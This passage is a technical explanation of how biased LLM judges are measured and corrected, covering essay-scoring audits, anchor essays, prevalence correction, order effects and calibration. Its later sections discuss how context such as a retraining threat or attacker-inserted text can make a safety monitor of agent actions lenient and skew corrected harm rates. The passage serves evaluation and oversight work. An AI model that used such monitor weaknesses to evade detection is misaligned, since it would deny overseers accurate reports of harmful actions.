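The thresholds also show whether a judge uses the scale sensibly. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine models answer ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. On the questions about violence and genocide, some thresholds were out of order, so some middle answers were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well on the violence question (0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect), so agreement between judges does not show that their scale works.

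The model also predicts a mark for each judge, item and criterion. The gap between the actual and predicted marks is called the residual, and correcting for severity does not remove it. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by 17 small judges and, separately, by eight people. The two groups' quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of their residuals correlated at only 0.15. The judges therefore tended to be erratic on different cases than people were, so a developer can't reliably find those cases by asking which ones people find hard.

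The equation has no term for context. An angry email's effect therefore looks like severity in the judge if the email precedes every essay, and makes essays look worse than they are if it precedes only some of them. To separate the email's effect from the judge's severity and the essays' quality, a developer can have the judge score the same essays with and without the email, and add a term for the email to the equation.

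### Sunkavalli's audit of essay judges

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of twelve essay judges shows how much a judge's scale can differ from a human one. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. The audit used 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, with human scores from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

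The judges' correlations with the human scores were nevertheless all between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference does not affect correlation, so taking 189 points off every essay would not change it. A school that used correlation alone to choose a judge could choose either of these two.

New versions of a model changed its severity too.

| Version change | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
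| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, though some of each change may be due to the hosting platform's software. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between one year and the next, its average would fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote equally well.

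Two of Sunkavalli's predictions failed. One was that a new version of a judge would change severity without changing agreement with human scores, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. The other was that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement measure, and chance could produce reversals of up to about 0.107. The test could have missed smaller reversals, but there is no evidence that severity misleads a developer who only ranks judges by agreement.

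### What anchor essays repair

The simplest correction subtracts the judge's average difference from human scores on the anchor essays. In tests Sunkavalli added after the main study, this reduced the typical error, averaged over the judges, from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More anchors would help little, because the correction removes only the constant part of a judge's error. Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error (root mean square) of 243 points and an average difference of −189. Removing that difference would still leave an error of about 153 points, the square root of 243² − 189². Some of that error may come from the human scores, which were taken from practice websites and included only one set of marks per essay.

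The remaining error can change whether an essay passes. With the pass mark at 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays before correction. Correction with 100 anchors cut this to 10 per cent, but the judge then wrongly passed 16 per cent, so 26 per cent of its decisions were still wrong.

Subtracting one number from a judge's scores can't correct severity that varies with the essay's quality. On two of the four English tasks, the judges were harsher on better essays, and on another they were more lenient on them. A correction also may not transfer to a new rubric. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

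Anchors also help monitor a judge for changes between versions. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions of the judge gave at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting four of the five version changes. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays.

### Why repeated scoring doesn't help accuracy

Repeated scoring can remove only the random variation between calls, which accounted for 8 per cent of the variance in Sunkavalli's data. Differences in how severely the judges scored accounted for 17 per cent, and their differing reactions to particular essays accounted for another 14 per cent.

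The usual measure of repeatability is

φ = V / (V + R/k),

where V is the variance between essays, R is the variance between repeated calls and k is the number of calls. With the average figures from the audit, V = 13,716 and R = 1,877, φ is 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for three. The formula does not include the human scores, so a judge could reach 0.96 while marking every essay 189 points too low.

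Halo is harder to measure. Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model and checked whether a rater's residuals on different criteria were correlated. The same human raters had correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed on their own and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed together with the AI models. Comparing halo figures from separate analyses is therefore meaningless, which is one reason the audit's first comparison between models and people was not valid.

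### Correcting an error rate

A developer may only need to know how common something is. Suppose a monitor flags some of an agent's actions as harmful. Let π be the true share of harmful actions, s the monitor's sensitivity (the share of harmful actions it flags) and c its specificity (the share of harmless actions it passes). The share it flags is

p = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π),

and solving for π gives

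π = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges, estimating s and c from anchors. If 10 per cent of actions are harmful, a monitor with an s of 0.90 and a c of 0.95 flags 13.5 per cent of actions. The correction gives 0.085/0.85, which is the true rate of 10 per cent.

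Suppose something in the context makes the monitor lenient and s falls to 0.63. This relative fall of 30 per cent is about as large as the biggest one Gupta and colleagues found when they told judges about the consequences of their scores. The monitor now flags 10.8 per cent of actions. A developer who still uses the old s and c calculates a rate of 0.058/0.85, or about 6.8 per cent, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. Collecting more data would not help. With 10,000 actions and 500 anchors of each kind, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 4.5 to 9 per cent, which excludes the true value.

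The flagged share alone can't show what went wrong. If only 1 per cent of actions were harmful and a suspicious state had lowered c to 0.90, with s still at 0.90, the monitor would also flag 10.8 per cent. The "corrected" rate would again be 6.8 per cent, this time nearly seven times too high.

The correction works even if harmful actions are more common among the anchors than in real use. But s and c must be the same in both, as Lee and colleagues explain. Contamination breaks that assumption whenever it affects real items and anchors differently.

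Studies that correct for a judge's errors often have to assume, without testing it, that its error rates on the anchors, the items with known answers, also hold for the other items. Jain and colleagues used human labels for five models' feedback to estimate their judges' error rates, and reduced the largest error in estimated quality to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a four-vote veto. They call it a strong assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review comments, but its anchors included no pairs of human-written comments. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

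*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when a judge's error rates differ between models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The correction divides by s + c − 1, which is small for a weak judge, so it magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

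Fiedler had more success with separate human labels for each model. This method takes the share of labelled answers that are correct and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's results on the labelled and unlabelled answers. The fraction is smaller when the judge is weak. The estimate correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true gap.

A judge with very low sensitivity is hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge has a 20 per cent chance of catching each of five independent faults, it will miss all five about a third of the time, so a report of no faults is weak evidence that there are none.

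Sometimes a developer is better off using only human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbots and found that averaging a given number of human labels gave a more precise estimate than using the same number to correct any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge could give the more precise estimate.

### Modelling the effect of order

When a judge reads many items in one prompt, its errors can depend on its earlier verdicts. Li and Ding describe this with

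P(accept) = σ(θ + βY + γF + u),

where θ is the item's quality in the judge's view. Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous item, F is 1 for the first item in the batch, and both are otherwise 0. The last term, u, allows some batches to get a more lenient judge than others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, β was −0.53, so an item with a 70 per cent chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 58 per cent chance after an acceptance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the first position mattered most. With six equally good items, the fitted model accepts the first 91 per cent of the time and the second 42 per cent.

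Li and Ding checked the fitted models on 100 new batches. The models' 95 per cent prediction intervals contained 34 of 36 measures of how acceptances and rejections followed each other. This supports the models as descriptions of the judges' sequences of decisions, but not as explanations of the judges' internal workings.

Averaging each item's verdicts over many random orders is enough for ranking. Every item appears in roughly the same mix of contexts, and a better item is more likely to be accepted in each, so it gets a higher acceptance rate if the gap in quality is large enough. A developer can also balance the orders with a Williams square, in which each item appears equally often in every position and follows every other item equally often. In simulations based on Haiku, balancing raised the chance of picking the best of six items by 1 to 3 percentage points. It made no detectable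 difference in simulations based on Gemini, whose acceptance rate barely depended on position.

Comparing groups of items is harder, because acceptance rates are not proportional to quality. Suppose group A has two items with qualities of −1 and 3, and group B has two items with a quality of 1, so both groups average 1. The table gives each group's average acceptance rate in an ordinary state and in a harsher one that subtracts 2 from every item.

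| State of the judge | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 73% |
| Harsher | 39% | 27% |

The ordinary judge seems to prefer group B and the harsher one group A, though neither group's average quality has changed. Random ordering can't fix this, because the difference comes from the groups' different spreads. If a funder cares about how many proposals pass rather than average quality on a logit scale, acceptance rates are the right measure, but the table shows that they still depend on the judge's state.

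More data can make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Li and Ding simulated two groups with equal average quality but different spreads. The usual comparison of acceptance rates showed a false difference 18 per cent of the time with 30 batches and 55 per cent of the time with 150. Fitting the model and comparing the average values of θ kept false positives at about 4 to 6 per cent. A Williams square did not help here because it reduces random variation but not the bias.

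Li and Ding also tried simple averages and the fitted model on a real comparison, in which three AI judges decided whether pairs of statistical terms had a meaningful connection. Each pair came from one of two statistical methods, and human evaluators had earlier favoured one of them. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, both analyses ranked that method higher. With Haiku, only the fitted model did. With Gemini, the simple averages ranked the other method higher with high confidence, while the fitted model found no clear difference.

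This example is encouraging but limited. The judges were unanimous on many pairs, and when a judge always accepts a pair, the data put no upper limit on θ. Li and Ding therefore had to add an assumption about plausible values, and that assumption could affect the size of the result. The model also assumes that an earlier acceptance has the same effect on every item, and it leaves out the text of neighbouring items. It is meant to recover the judge's own opinion, which may still be wrong.

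### Calibrated judges can still be biased

Typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, offer a direct test of whether calibration prevents bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested eight of them in October 2026 and found that better-calibrated models were not less biased. On a set of real user questions, one model, Tev1 4B, stated confidence that differed from its accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points, but swapping the order of two answers changed 24 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. Solar Decide had the worst calibration, with an average gap of 25 points, and the fewest detected biases, partly because its verdicts varied so much at random that biases were hard to detect.

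A judge can be well calibrated overall and still biased, because calibration is an average over many answers. Suppose a judge gives each of 100 answers a 0.8 probability of being correct, and half of the answers have a cheerful tone. If 35 of the 50 cheerful answers and 45 of the 50 plain ones are correct, the total is 80 out of 100 and the judge looks perfectly calibrated, but it overrates the cheerful answers and underrates the plain ones.

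A stated probability can still help a developer choose which verdicts to recheck. For most cues, the typed decision models changed 30 per cent of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. However, an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer changed even confident verdicts. On about a fifth of prompts, some cues also moved the probability by more than 0.10 without changing the verdict, which would matter if the probability were used as a reward in training.

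### Judging anchors in the same states

Calibration works only if the judge scores the anchors in the same states as the real items. If a school has essays graded in batches of 25, it should put the anchor essays in random positions in ordinary batches, with the same instructions and model version. Scoring the anchors one at a time would not show how the judge scores essays in batches. Xie and Alanwar recommend that anyone who grades in batches also report how often the verdicts match those given when items are graded one at a time.

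The mix of states must also be the same for the anchors as for the real actions. If 30 per cent of real actions reach the monitor with a threat of retraining, and the threat lowers s from 0.90 to 0.63, the average s is 0.82. Anchors with the same share of threats would give that average, and the correction would return the true rate of 10 per cent. The shares must match separately for harmful and harmless actions, because s depends only on the harmful ones and c only on the harmless ones. If threats mostly accompany harmful actions, it is safer to estimate s and c with and without a threat, and correct each group of actions separately.

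This takes a fair number of anchors. With 20 harmful anchors, an estimate of s near 0.63 has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, and with 200 the margin is about 7. Developers can include extra harmful actions among the anchors, since the correction works even when harmful actions are more common there than in real use.

A fresh call with a fixed prompt makes the condition easier to meet, because anchors and real items then have the same context. But an attacker can put new text inside the item, and an anchor set can't measure the effect of an attack its makers didn't anticipate.
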